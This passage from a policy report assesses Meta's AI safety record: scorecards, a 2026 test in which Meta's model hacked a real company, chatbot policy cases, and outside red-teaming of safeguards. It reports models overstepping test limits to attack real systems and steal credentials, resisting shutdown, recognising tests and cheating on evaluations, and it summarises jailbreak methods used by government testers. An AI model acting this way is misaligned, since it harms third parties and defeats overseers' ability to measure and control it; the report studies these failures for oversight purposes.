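*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the study most directly relevant to Meta's argument. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, based on the commitments' wording, and answered them for all 16 companies that had signed by 2024.

The researchers accepted only evidence that a company had itself published by the end of 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside research, whether it helped or hurt the company. When a question concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, which for Meta was Llama 3.3.

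Two researchers answered every question separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call substantial. But about half of the final answers were yes, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Meta tied with Amazon for fifth place at 67%, and Apple came last with 13%.

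| Promise | Meta's points | Average of the 16 companies | What Meta missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 2 of 3 | 35% | Covering every listed danger |
| Sharing information | 3 of 4 | 53% | Giving the government non-public information |
| Protecting model weights | 0 of 3 | 17% | Secure storage, detection of insider threats, restricted access |
| Rewards for finding flaws | 1 of 2 | 34% | A separate reward scheme for AI |
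| Marking AI-generated content | 4 of 4 | 92% | Nothing |
| Public reports | 5 of 7 | 64% | Societal risks, results of adversarial testing |
| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 | 55% | Evidence that its trust and safety team has real power |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | 35% | Helping citizens understand AI |

(One table in the study puts the average for protecting weights at 23%, because it gives Palantir full marks where the text gives it none.)

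Meta earned all three of its points for sharing information through its membership of the Frontier Model Forum and a government consortium, so it could have earned them without ever warning anyone about a particular danger. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the fourth point, through their testing agreements with the US institute. Meta had argued that it kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure.

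Meta may have lost a point because the scoring used Llama 3.3. That model's card described adversarial testing without giving the results, but Meta had published results for the larger Llama 3.1 405B earlier that year.

### One question, from evidence to score

A company gets the point for coverage only if its red teaming covers all five areas named in the White House text, which include tool use and self-replication.

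For Meta, Wang and colleagues relied on the paper the company sent the British government in 2023. They found that Meta tested for several dangers, including weapons and privacy violations, but found no evidence that it tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use. They therefore gave it zero instead of the point that would have brought its total to 70%.

Part of this reasoning was out of date, because Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 described tests in which the model used tools. But the zero was still correct under the rubric. When Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* asked Meta about self-replication in 2024, a spokesperson said that the company didn't specifically test for it, so the lack of published evidence did reflect the lack of a test. Meta did test for autonomous hacking, which the spokesperson said could be considered a precursor.

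The scorers seem to have been less strict with Anthropic, one of only two companies to earn this point. In explaining their decision, they mention national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not tool use or self-replication. Elsewhere they note that Anthropic published tests for autonomous replication, so it may well have deserved the point, but their explanation doesn't show that it did.

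### Whether the zero for protecting weights is fair

Meta's worst result was for protecting model weights. The researchers scored companies on whether they store weights securely, have a programme to detect insider threats, and restrict access to staff who need it. Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats, but the researchers found no evidence that it had begun.

Theft of weights is hardly a concern for a model that anyone can download, and the White House promise covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights. Wang and colleagues gave companies that don't make audio or images all four points for marking AI-generated content, but they made no similar allowance for companies that publish their weights.

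If Meta had received the three points for weights by default, it would have scored 77%, level with Google. A better correction would leave out the questions that don't apply to each company. Meta would then have 20 points out of 27, or 74%. Anthropic, which received four points by default for content marking, would have 20 out of 26, or 77%. Anthropic's lead over Meta would shrink from 13 percentage points to three.

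But a full exemption would be too generous to Meta. Every open-weight model is unreleased until the day it comes out, and a thief who took it early could spread a version that Meta had not finished testing. Meta also needs to protect any model it decides is too dangerous to publish. The questions were reasonable, though Meta's zero reflects a lack of published evidence and doesn't show that its security was poor. Companies have some reason to keep security details secret, but at least one company satisfied each of the three questions.

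Meta would have a much weaker case for an exemption now, since it keeps Muse Wonder closed.

### The AI Safety Index and the Muse models

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers more of Meta's conduct. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, using company documents, test results, journalism and a survey, which Meta answered. Seven outside experts then weighed the evidence as they saw fit and gave letter grades in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The overall score is an average on the American college scale, where an A is worth 4 and a D is worth 1.

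Meta got a D+, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The table compares that grade with Meta's grades in Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Area | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | F (0.65), last of 6 | D (1.10), 6th of 8 | D+ (1.32), 4th of 9 |
| Risk assessment | D+ | D | D+ |
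| Current harms | D | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | F | D+ | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance | D- | D | D+ |
| Information sharing | F | D- | D+ |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Meta rose because Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai, which had both been slightly ahead of it, fell below 0.9. Meta's old score of 1.10 would also have put it fourth.

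Still, Meta's score has doubled since 2024. The clearest gain is in safety frameworks, where Meta had no framework to grade until February 2025. Its grade for current harms fell, but the institute had added questions about safety incidents and military use, so the two grades aren't directly comparable.

Of these scorecards, only the Summer 2026 edition covers Muse. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, after the first Muse Spark safety report and Meta's new framework came out, but before Muse Spark 1.1, the open-weight release, Muse Wonder, and Zuckerberg's plan to have Meta's board review releases.

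The D+ for risk assessment seems harsh. On the index's scale, a D means fragmented testing with no external review, and a C means partial testing with "little external input". The Muse Spark report, with its helpful-only model and outside tests by Apollo Research and Irregular, is closer to the description of a C. Meta also received this grade in 2024, although it now discloses far more.

According to the Future of Life Institute, the deepest access Meta gave outside testers was to a model without safety training or filters, and they finished their tests before the model was broadly used inside the company, while OpenAI's outside tests were finished after such use. Meta's own report made this strength less clear because it didn't specify Meta's financial ties to the testers or whether they could publish freely. The institute's index entry on these tests lists Scale AI but doesn't mention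 Meta's stake in it.

### How the panel judged Meta's framework

SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes its own ratings of safety frameworks, supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for this part of the index, but the panel assigned the grades. Meta received a C-, its best grade in any area but lower than those of Anthropic (B-), OpenAI (C+) and Google DeepMind (C).

Reviewers praised Meta's "strong threat modeling" but thought its treatment of chemical and biological risks was inadequate. That criticism is consistent with the framework's example limits for biological safeguards, which are loose.

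Reviewers also complained that the framework narrowed the range of risks it covered and did not disclose its thresholds. Neither complaint fits the 2026 text very well, since Meta added loss of control to those risks and published some pass marks. Meta's thresholds still depend heavily on judgement, which may be what the reviewers meant. They were right that the framework gave the board no power over releases.

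The index says that Meta and its three leading rivals "weakened or voided" their promises to pause. For Meta, "weakened" is the accurate word, because its 2026 framework still forbids developing a critical model without adequate safeguards.

The institute isn't a neutral party. Fortune (2025) reported that its president, Max Tegmark, blamed a lack of regulation for the industry's poor grades. The institute also chose the criteria the experts used to grade companies. Under information sharing, these include whether companies endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and whether they answered the institute's own survey. A company could share everything it knows about its models and still fail the criterion about superintelligence.

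### The fall in the Transparency Index

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies' disclosure on 100 indicators, covering how a company builds a model, what the model is like and how people use it. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), researchers examined Llama 4 as Meta's flagship model, and Meta prepared its own report for them.

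Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta's transparency score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31. The average also fell, from 58 to about 40. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta dropped from first place in 2023 to fifth.

The researchers had changed the questions and made some harder, so the drop in Meta's score from 60 to 31 overstates how much less it disclosed. But every company faced the new questions, and of the nine scored in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, only Mistral, which lost 37 points, fell further than Meta. Some loss of transparency would be expected, since Meta released Llama 4 without a research paper.

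Meta scored in the bottom half, one point behind DeepSeek, even though it published model weights and open-weight developers scored higher on average than closed ones. Someone with the weights can run a model without learning what data Meta trained it on or how Meta tested it.

### Where the scores conflict

Meta trails Anthropic in all three assessments, but the assessments aren't fully independent of one another. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the White House study and the Transparency Index, and the study's method came from the index.

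The assessments disagree about OpenAI. It came first in the White House study and second in the AI Safety Index, but ranked below Meta on transparency among the six companies Stanford has followed since 2023. A company can also be very open about its models without showing that it tests them well for danger. IBM scored 95 out of 100 for transparency but got no points for red teaming in the White House study.

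The White House promise was either to create rewards for finding flaws in AI or to add AI to an existing scheme. Meta added AI to its existing bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws, and that should have been enough. But Wang and colleagues made each option a separate question, so Meta got only half marks.

Transformer agreed that Meta technically met the promise, but objected that Meta's scheme excluded jailbreaks and help with misuse. The Future of Life Institute seems to contradict itself. Its summary praises Meta for a bounty that covers catastrophic risks, but its detailed evidence describes one limited to privacy and security.

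The two assessments differed even more on child safety. The White House study gave Meta a point for working with organisations that fight child sexual abuse. Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents detection of this abuse, but they had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. The AI Safety Index allows evidence from courts and journalists, and one of its reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety on Meta's services.

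### What public evidence can't settle

Suppose Orrin, the invented developer from earlier, spends three months testing whether its model can copy itself and tells no one. A rival spends an afternoon on a similar test and publishes a paragraph about it. A scorer who relies on public documents may give a point only to the rival.

Outside evidence helps only a little with this problem. The AI Safety Index's reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. They could do so because that conduct was public. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that, for most of what happens inside a company, it has to assume official reports are true.

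Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on how they kept each promise, perhaps six months after making it. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its promises alongside its actions. A similar page from Meta would make the company easier to score and might raise its score, but readers would still have to trust Meta's account.

An auditor with access to internal records could check that account. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of an Illinois law, the state will require large frontier developers to hire one every year from 2028. The auditor will see unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer or be paid according to the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. The audit would show whether Meta had followed its own framework, though the law lets Meta decide how strict that framework is.

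## Incidents and disclosures that tested Meta's internal checks

Until Illinois's audits begin, outsiders learn how well Meta's internal checks work mainly when one fails and a reporter or senator looks into it. In August 2026, Meta admitted the most serious known failure: one of its models had broken into a real company's systems during a test of its hacking ability.

### How a test reached a real company

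The Information first reported the break-in on August 5. Its sources identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had released in July, and one said the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta confirmed the break-in the same day in a statement quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). A spokesperson said that a "misconfiguration by Irregular", the security company that tests Meta's models, had accidentally given one model internet access, and that the model had then "exploited a security vulnerability". Meta didn't name the victim or give the date of the break-in, and according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test*, it didn't specify the model either.

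Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, an undated post that was online by mid-August. Irregular had built a scenario in which a model helps a malicious employee of an invented company get into a database. Its engineers checked whether any real company had the invented name, but they missed a little-known website. The model's instructions included that name, along with addresses inside the simulated network. In nearly all runs, models attacked the simulation, but in a handful they attacked the real website, which they could reach because the test environment had internet access. The website had weak security, and some models took credentials and got into a production database.

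Irregular tests models for several developers and didn't say which model did what. It attributed Meta's case and the other later ones to the same problem that Anthropic had first disclosed on July 30. The connection was already open, so no model had to break out of the test environment.

Meta had already given Muse Spark 1.1 a high cyber rating as a precaution, so the break-in didn't reveal an ability that Meta had ruled out. But nobody appears to have noticed the break-in while it was happening. Irregular usually tests models before their release. If the break-in happened during the tests behind Meta's July safety report, Meta published the report and released the model without knowing that the model had attacked a real company.

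### Who noticed, and how late

The discovery began on July 21, when Meta's rival OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broken into Hugging Face. The disclosure prompted Anthropic, another rival, to search its own records, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's staff began the search on July 23, stopped all hacking tests that day, and had found three incidents by July 24. They told Irregular on July 27.

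Irregular then told OpenAI on July 29, according to OpenAI (2026). An Irregular spokesperson said it had notified all the relevant labs in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Meta hasn't explained how it found out, but it very probably heard from Irregular.

Irregular argues that such incidents are hard to spot. The logs of a hacking test are full of attacks by design, and these incidents came late in long runs, in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Irregular also typically has only 48 to 72 hours to finish a set of tests. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, told Osmonbekov (2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*) that she was taken aback that the developers weren't monitoring their models in real time.

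Moussouris is right about tests that should run offline, because testers can notice an internet connection without having to tell permitted hacking from forbidden hacking. Irregular's difficulty is more serious in tests that need internet access to be realistic, because a connection there isn't suspicious in itself.

Meta and Anthropic also describe the mistake differently. Meta attributed it to Irregular. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, admitted that both could have checked more carefully, and said it would approach the fixes as if it were responsible. A source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Meta's arrangement may have been different from Anthropic's, but its one-sentence explanation was probably incomplete. If Meta wants its own testing to replace a legal duty, it has to supervise the contractors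 who do that testing.

### How four companies disclosed the same problem

Google confirmed on September 18 that its models had broken into three companies in May, during tests that Irregular ran. Google was the fourth developer to report an intrusion from Irregular's tests.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public statement | July 30 | August 4 | August 5 | September 18 |
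| What came before it | Its own review of 141,006 test runs | A warning from Irregular | A report in The Information | A report in the Wall Street Journal |
| Models | Two named, one unreleased model described | Not named | Not named | Gemini, version not given |
| Account of what happened | Detailed, for each incident | A few paragraphs | A few sentences | A short confirmation |
| Contact with victims | Reached two of three, still trying the third | Said that affected parties had been told | Not mentioned in its statement | Said that it had contacted them |

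Meta made a statement within about two weeks of Irregular's warning, while Google took about seven. The companies differed more in how much they volunteered. Meta's statement followed a leak, and a reporter for the American broadcaster NPR called it "very brief and vague" (Huo, 2026, *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*). Meta released it on the same day it previewed Muse Code, a tool that writes software.

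Meta told Osmonbekov that it was still investigating and would publish "a full retrospective". Waiting for the facts is reasonable, but Meta doesn't appear to have published the retrospective by early December, four months later.

Anthropic's experience shows the value of reviewing incidents a second time. In July it judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well models act as people intend). It opened talks with METR about an outside review and reported changes to its practices in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, Anthropic concluded more harshly in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. By then it had also disclosed a fourth incident. Meta's short statement left no way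 to tell whether Muse Spark 1.1 behaved similarly. The model might have believed throughout that it was in a simulation, or it might have realised that the target was real and carried on.

Irregular's conduct matters too, because Meta presents it as an independent tester. *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported Irregular's results for the first Muse model, but Irregular let its customers speak first about the break-ins. It wrote in one passage that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", and in another that it had allowed time for "some of the relevant parties". The second version is more accurate, since Google said nothing publicly for another month. This discretion leaves the public dependent on the developer for disclosure, though a testing company has good reasons to be discreet about its clients.

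### A senator's 18 questions

In an August 7 letter to Zuckerberg, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, argued that the incidents showed an urgent need for federal oversight, including testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose (Blunt Rochester, 2026). She asked 18 questions, many in several parts, and requested written answers by September 7.

Some of her requests would establish basic facts. She asked for a timeline from the model's first unauthorised action to the repair, and for the date Meta told the victim. She also asked for the model's full instructions and complete transcripts of the test. Those would show what the model had understood about its target, which is the main thing missing from Meta's account.

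Other questions were about Meta's internal checks. Blunt Rochester asked who at Meta could approve running a model with weakened refusals, whether staff had followed the company's own procedures, and whether anyone had watched the test live. She also asked whether Meta had informed a federal agency and whether any Meta model had previously reached outside systems without permission. Her last question was about tests of whether models try to gain resources, copy their weights or resist being shut down. Apollo Research had reported behaviour of this kind in the first Muse Spark.

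Blunt Rochester overstated one point in her letter when she described "successful efforts" by the models to gain internet access. In Irregular's tests, the models already had it. Her questions were still worth answering, but no reply from Meta appears to be public, and a single senator can't compel one.

Officials told developers that the White House's voluntary tests wouldn't apply to open-weight models such as Llama, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). The exemption didn't cover Muse Spark 1.1, which was closed, but would have covered Muse Spark Open if it still applied in October.

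### Chatbot rules and automated reviews

Two cases from 2025 concern Meta's product policies, not a model's ability to cause a catastrophe. They are still relevant because, in both, Meta relied on its own staff or software to determine which risks were acceptable.

On August 14, 2025, Reuters described an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what Meta's chatbots could say. The rules permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the examples were wrong and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and that the company should never have allowed such conversations.

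People from several departments had considered this risk and approved written rules about it, and Meta withdrew the rules only after an outsider read them. In a letter the following month, Markey (2025), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, complained that Meta had ignored him when he asked in 2023 whether it had studied how chatbots affect young users socially and emotionally.

In January 2026 Reuters published another story, claiming in the headline that Zuckerberg had blocked curbs on sexual chatbot conversations with minors. Stone replied that one of the story's own documents contradicted the headline, because it recorded Zuckerberg's belief that Meta should block "explicit" conversations with young people (Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026)). His reply is only a partial answer, because an executive can want to block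 explicit conversations and still resist broader limits.

In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of the privacy and social risks of new features. Human reviewers had previously done most of these assessments. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, which would list the risks and the conditions for launch. The team would then confirm that it had met those conditions.

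Meta responded that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. That division could be sensible, since minor changes such as a button's colour don't need a committee's review. But NPR's documents showed Meta also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. The questionnaire also gives the team that wants to launch a great deal of influence. NPR described a plan, so its report isn't evidence that an automated review let a harmful product through.

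### Why incidents are hard to count

After August 2026, Meta can't plausibly claim that its arrangements reliably keep hacking tests away from real companies, since one incident is enough to disprove that. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, cited the break-ins when he asked why Meta thought anyone could control a far more capable system. His worry may be justified, but a model's use of access that was left open is weak evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence.

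Incidents are also weak evidence of how often a system fails. Anthropic's July post described six problem runs among 141,006, or roughly one in 23,500. That rate could be misleading, because four of the six came from the scenario with the unlucky company name. If Anthropic had run that scenario 200 times, the rate within it would have been one in 50. Outsiders don't know how many problem runs Meta has had or how many runs it has done in total.

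Chance also affects which developers have incidents. Suppose two equally careful developers each put a model through 5,000 simulations, and one simulation in 10,000 goes wrong. Each developer has a 39% chance of at least one incident. Nearly half the time, only one of them will have an incident.

The failures that the four companies reported share a contractor and, by Irregular's account, largely a single faulty scenario, so they are not independent. The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has three AI-written entries for what appears to be the one Meta break-in, so anyone counting entries would attribute three intrusions to Meta. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports changes to the victim's systems. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage, and *Meta Fined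 for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026) combines the break-in with an unrelated court order.

Successful checks rarely become news. One exception came in October, when Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that Meta had repaired a flaw that could have let a Muse user into sensitive internal databases. Meta acted in time, which counts in its favour whoever found the flaw. It may have made many more such repairs that nobody outside the company has heard about.

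Disclosing more can also make a company look worse. In the NPR broadcast, Huo could report that Anthropic's models had stolen data and credentials because Anthropic had published the details. She could say only that Meta's model had hacked a company and that Meta wouldn't elaborate. Muse Spark 1.1 may have done less damage than Anthropic's models, or more. As long as disclosure is voluntary, a company that investigates thoroughly and publishes its findings gives critics more material than one that issues a few sentences.

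## What independent testers find that in-house testers miss, and where they fail

Neither government institute has announced a pre-release test of a Meta model, so Meta's record can't show what such a test would have found. Better evidence comes from an experiment with pollution audits in India and from government tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, takes readings and reports to the state's pollution regulator. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Many auditors charged less than it would have cost to take the readings, so they probably made some of them up.

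Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system with four parts. For two years, 233 of the 473 factories in their experiment, chosen at random, used the new system while the other 240 kept the old one.

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
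3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

The engineers also checked some factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

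The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. The auditors' pollution figures rose by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the engineers' readings, which removed nearly 70% of the under-reporting. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors.

Factories then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, actual pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, though a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that gap. When Duflo and colleagues limited those factories' influence, the gap shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

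Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished factories. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports changed a factory's behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

AI developers that hire outside testers create the same conflict of interest. Meta chose the firms that tested Muse Spark and didn't say who paid several of them. Developers could instead pay into a central fund that hires the testers, and an institute could recheck a random sample of each developer's results. Suppose Orrin, the invented developer from earlier, publishes 100 safety results, ten of which are wrong, and an institute reruns 20 at random. The institute would have about a 90% chance of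 picking at least one wrong result.

Other features of the experiment are harder to copy in AI testing. Two competent engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, but a model's score can depend heavily on the tester's methods, as Google's rerun of Meta's hacking tests showed. AI testing also has few agreed limits and few qualified testers, whereas Gujarat had legal limits to compare the readings with and 42 auditing firms in the first year.

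The auditors' main fault was dishonesty, but nobody has shown that Meta invents results. Meta's tests have other faults, such as small studies and attacks that don't adapt, which an honest outsider could repeat. The experiment also tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began.

### What government testers found in other developers' models

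OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer to carry out tasks for its user. CAISI got early access in July 2025, which helped its staff understand the system, and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

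CAISI's staff first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI had missed the flaws in its own testing, but fixed them within one business day. CAISI reported them only after the launch, so the case supports continued testing by specialists more than a fixed testing period before release.

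Anthropic made a bigger change after outside tests. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both institutes tested the filters that protect its models from jailbreaks, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them models with and without safeguards, early versions of the filters, internal documents and the filters' live scores. The work lasted about a year, with daily contact at critical times. The testers found several weaknesses, some before release and some after. One of their attacks exposed a general weakness in the design, and Anthropic rebuilt that part of its safeguards instead of blocking only the attack.

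GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, allows a closer comparison of in-house and outside testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 chip-hours, equivalent to running one AI chip for 80 years, on automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks. These work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. The best one it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI improved its safeguards. Four private organisations also attacked the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI dealt with all their findings before launch.

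UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own tests of an OpenAI model, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones the institute reported, and released the model even though the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

The institute had help that real attackers lack. It knew the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that checks conversations, and could see immediately whether the filters had detected an attack. A real attacker would probably need much longer. But the private organisations had most of the same help, so access alone doesn't explain the institute's success.

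These cases show that skilled outsiders can find serious problems after extensive in-house testing. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, they don't isolate the effect of independence, because UK AISI may have had better attackers, whom a developer could try to hire. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these accounts, and a company has more reason to publicise a flaw it fixed than one it decided not to fix. All three cases concern safeguards or product security. None shows an institute overturning a developer's judgement of how much dangerous knowledge a model has, which is the main question for a model with open weights.

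Repeated testing can also strengthen safeguards. From May to August 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI supplied models without some guardrails and switched off particular safeguards so the institute could test the others. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change its filters, product settings and enforcement.

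OpenAI also recruited 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety to attack ChatGPT Agent before launch, and 16 of their 110 attempts exceeded the company's risk thresholds, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*. By the end of the institute's work, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

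The British government reported a similar trend across developers in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. UK AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Since testers broke every system, their reports are much more useful if they include how long each break took.

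### Where outside testing fails

Outside testers often run out of time. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, it needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying that the final version blocked the jailbreak.

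A tight schedule or budget can also make a model look weaker than it is. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising an AI agent's computing limit changes its measured capability. A tester with a schedule as short as Irregular's may honestly report that a model can't do something it could do with a larger budget.

Outside testers also depend on the developer for access and information. In each of the cases above, OpenAI or Anthropic chose to provide special access, and some of it took custom engineering. Hurel and colleagues cite a British government finding that evaluators struggle to get the information they need. The European code of practice promises evaluators "sufficient access" without defining it. Developers have legitimate reasons for caution, because thieves could also reach a model through a tester's account or computer. But a developer that wants an easy test can give the same reasons,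 and an outsider will find it hard to tell whether they are sincere.

Few people have the skills for this work, and even a well-funded institute can make serious mistakes. UK AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that AI agents had taken action against real people and organisations during hacking tests in late July 2026, which it ran with internet access on and some safeguards off. Willison quotes the technical report, which counts 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 opened an account on GitHub, where programmers share code, and approached the maintainer of a real project as part of an attack. The attacks failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm.

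UK AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they must not do online, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute hadn't anticipated behaviour this severe. This is similar to what happened when Meta's contractor tested one of Meta's models. But the institute's security monitoring caught the activity after three days, and its staff contained it within about an hour, according to OpenAI. The institute then published a 35-page report, while Meta has published a few sentences. A public body has no product to sell, which may help explain the difference, although Anthropic was also open about its incidents.

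Politics can affect government testers too. Hurel and colleagues note that CAISI's new mandate in 2025 focused it on national security, including searching for hidden backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. That work is useful, but it could draw scarce staff away from looking for dangers in American models.

Officials may also favour companies that cooperate on other matters. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, relays an Axios interview in which Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whose department houses CAISI, said the government trusted Anthropic because it had "done what we asked". Two days later, a Pentagon official said Anthropic was still a "supply chain risk", a label it had received after refusing to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. There is no sign that either remark affected a test, but a developer in a dispute with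 the government could reasonably worry about giving it an unreleased model.

An outside tester can also become too close to the company it tests. UK AISI concluded that OpenAI's biological safeguards had become substantially stronger during their work together. That conclusion was probably right, but UK AISI was partly judging its own contribution.

Evaluation awareness is a problem for every tester. The auditors in Gujarat booked their visits in advance, so a factory could run more cleanly that day. The engineers avoided this by coming unannounced, but an AI model may recognise a test without being told. In April 2026, UK AISI described an experiment in which an AI agent in a sealed test environment identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite the institute's precautions.

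Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable, and that readers should also consider its findings on evaluation awareness. Models can also distort results by cheating. UK AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations and warned that its monitor probably missed some cases.

Developers have an advantage here because they have records of real use. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who had agreed to this use. It had the new model rewrite the last answer in each to estimate how often the model would break its rules in ordinary use. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.2. Real conversations should look less like tests than invented ones, but an outside institute can't use them without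 the developer's help.

### Independence, legal duty and publication

Independent testers, a legal duty and published results are separate remedies, and the evidence for them differs. People who call for better testing often ask for all three at once.

| Evidence | Independent tester | Legal duty | Results published | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | No | Yes | No | Auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within limits |
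| Gujarat, new system | Largely | Yes | No | False reports fell by about 80%, and the dirtiest factories polluted less |
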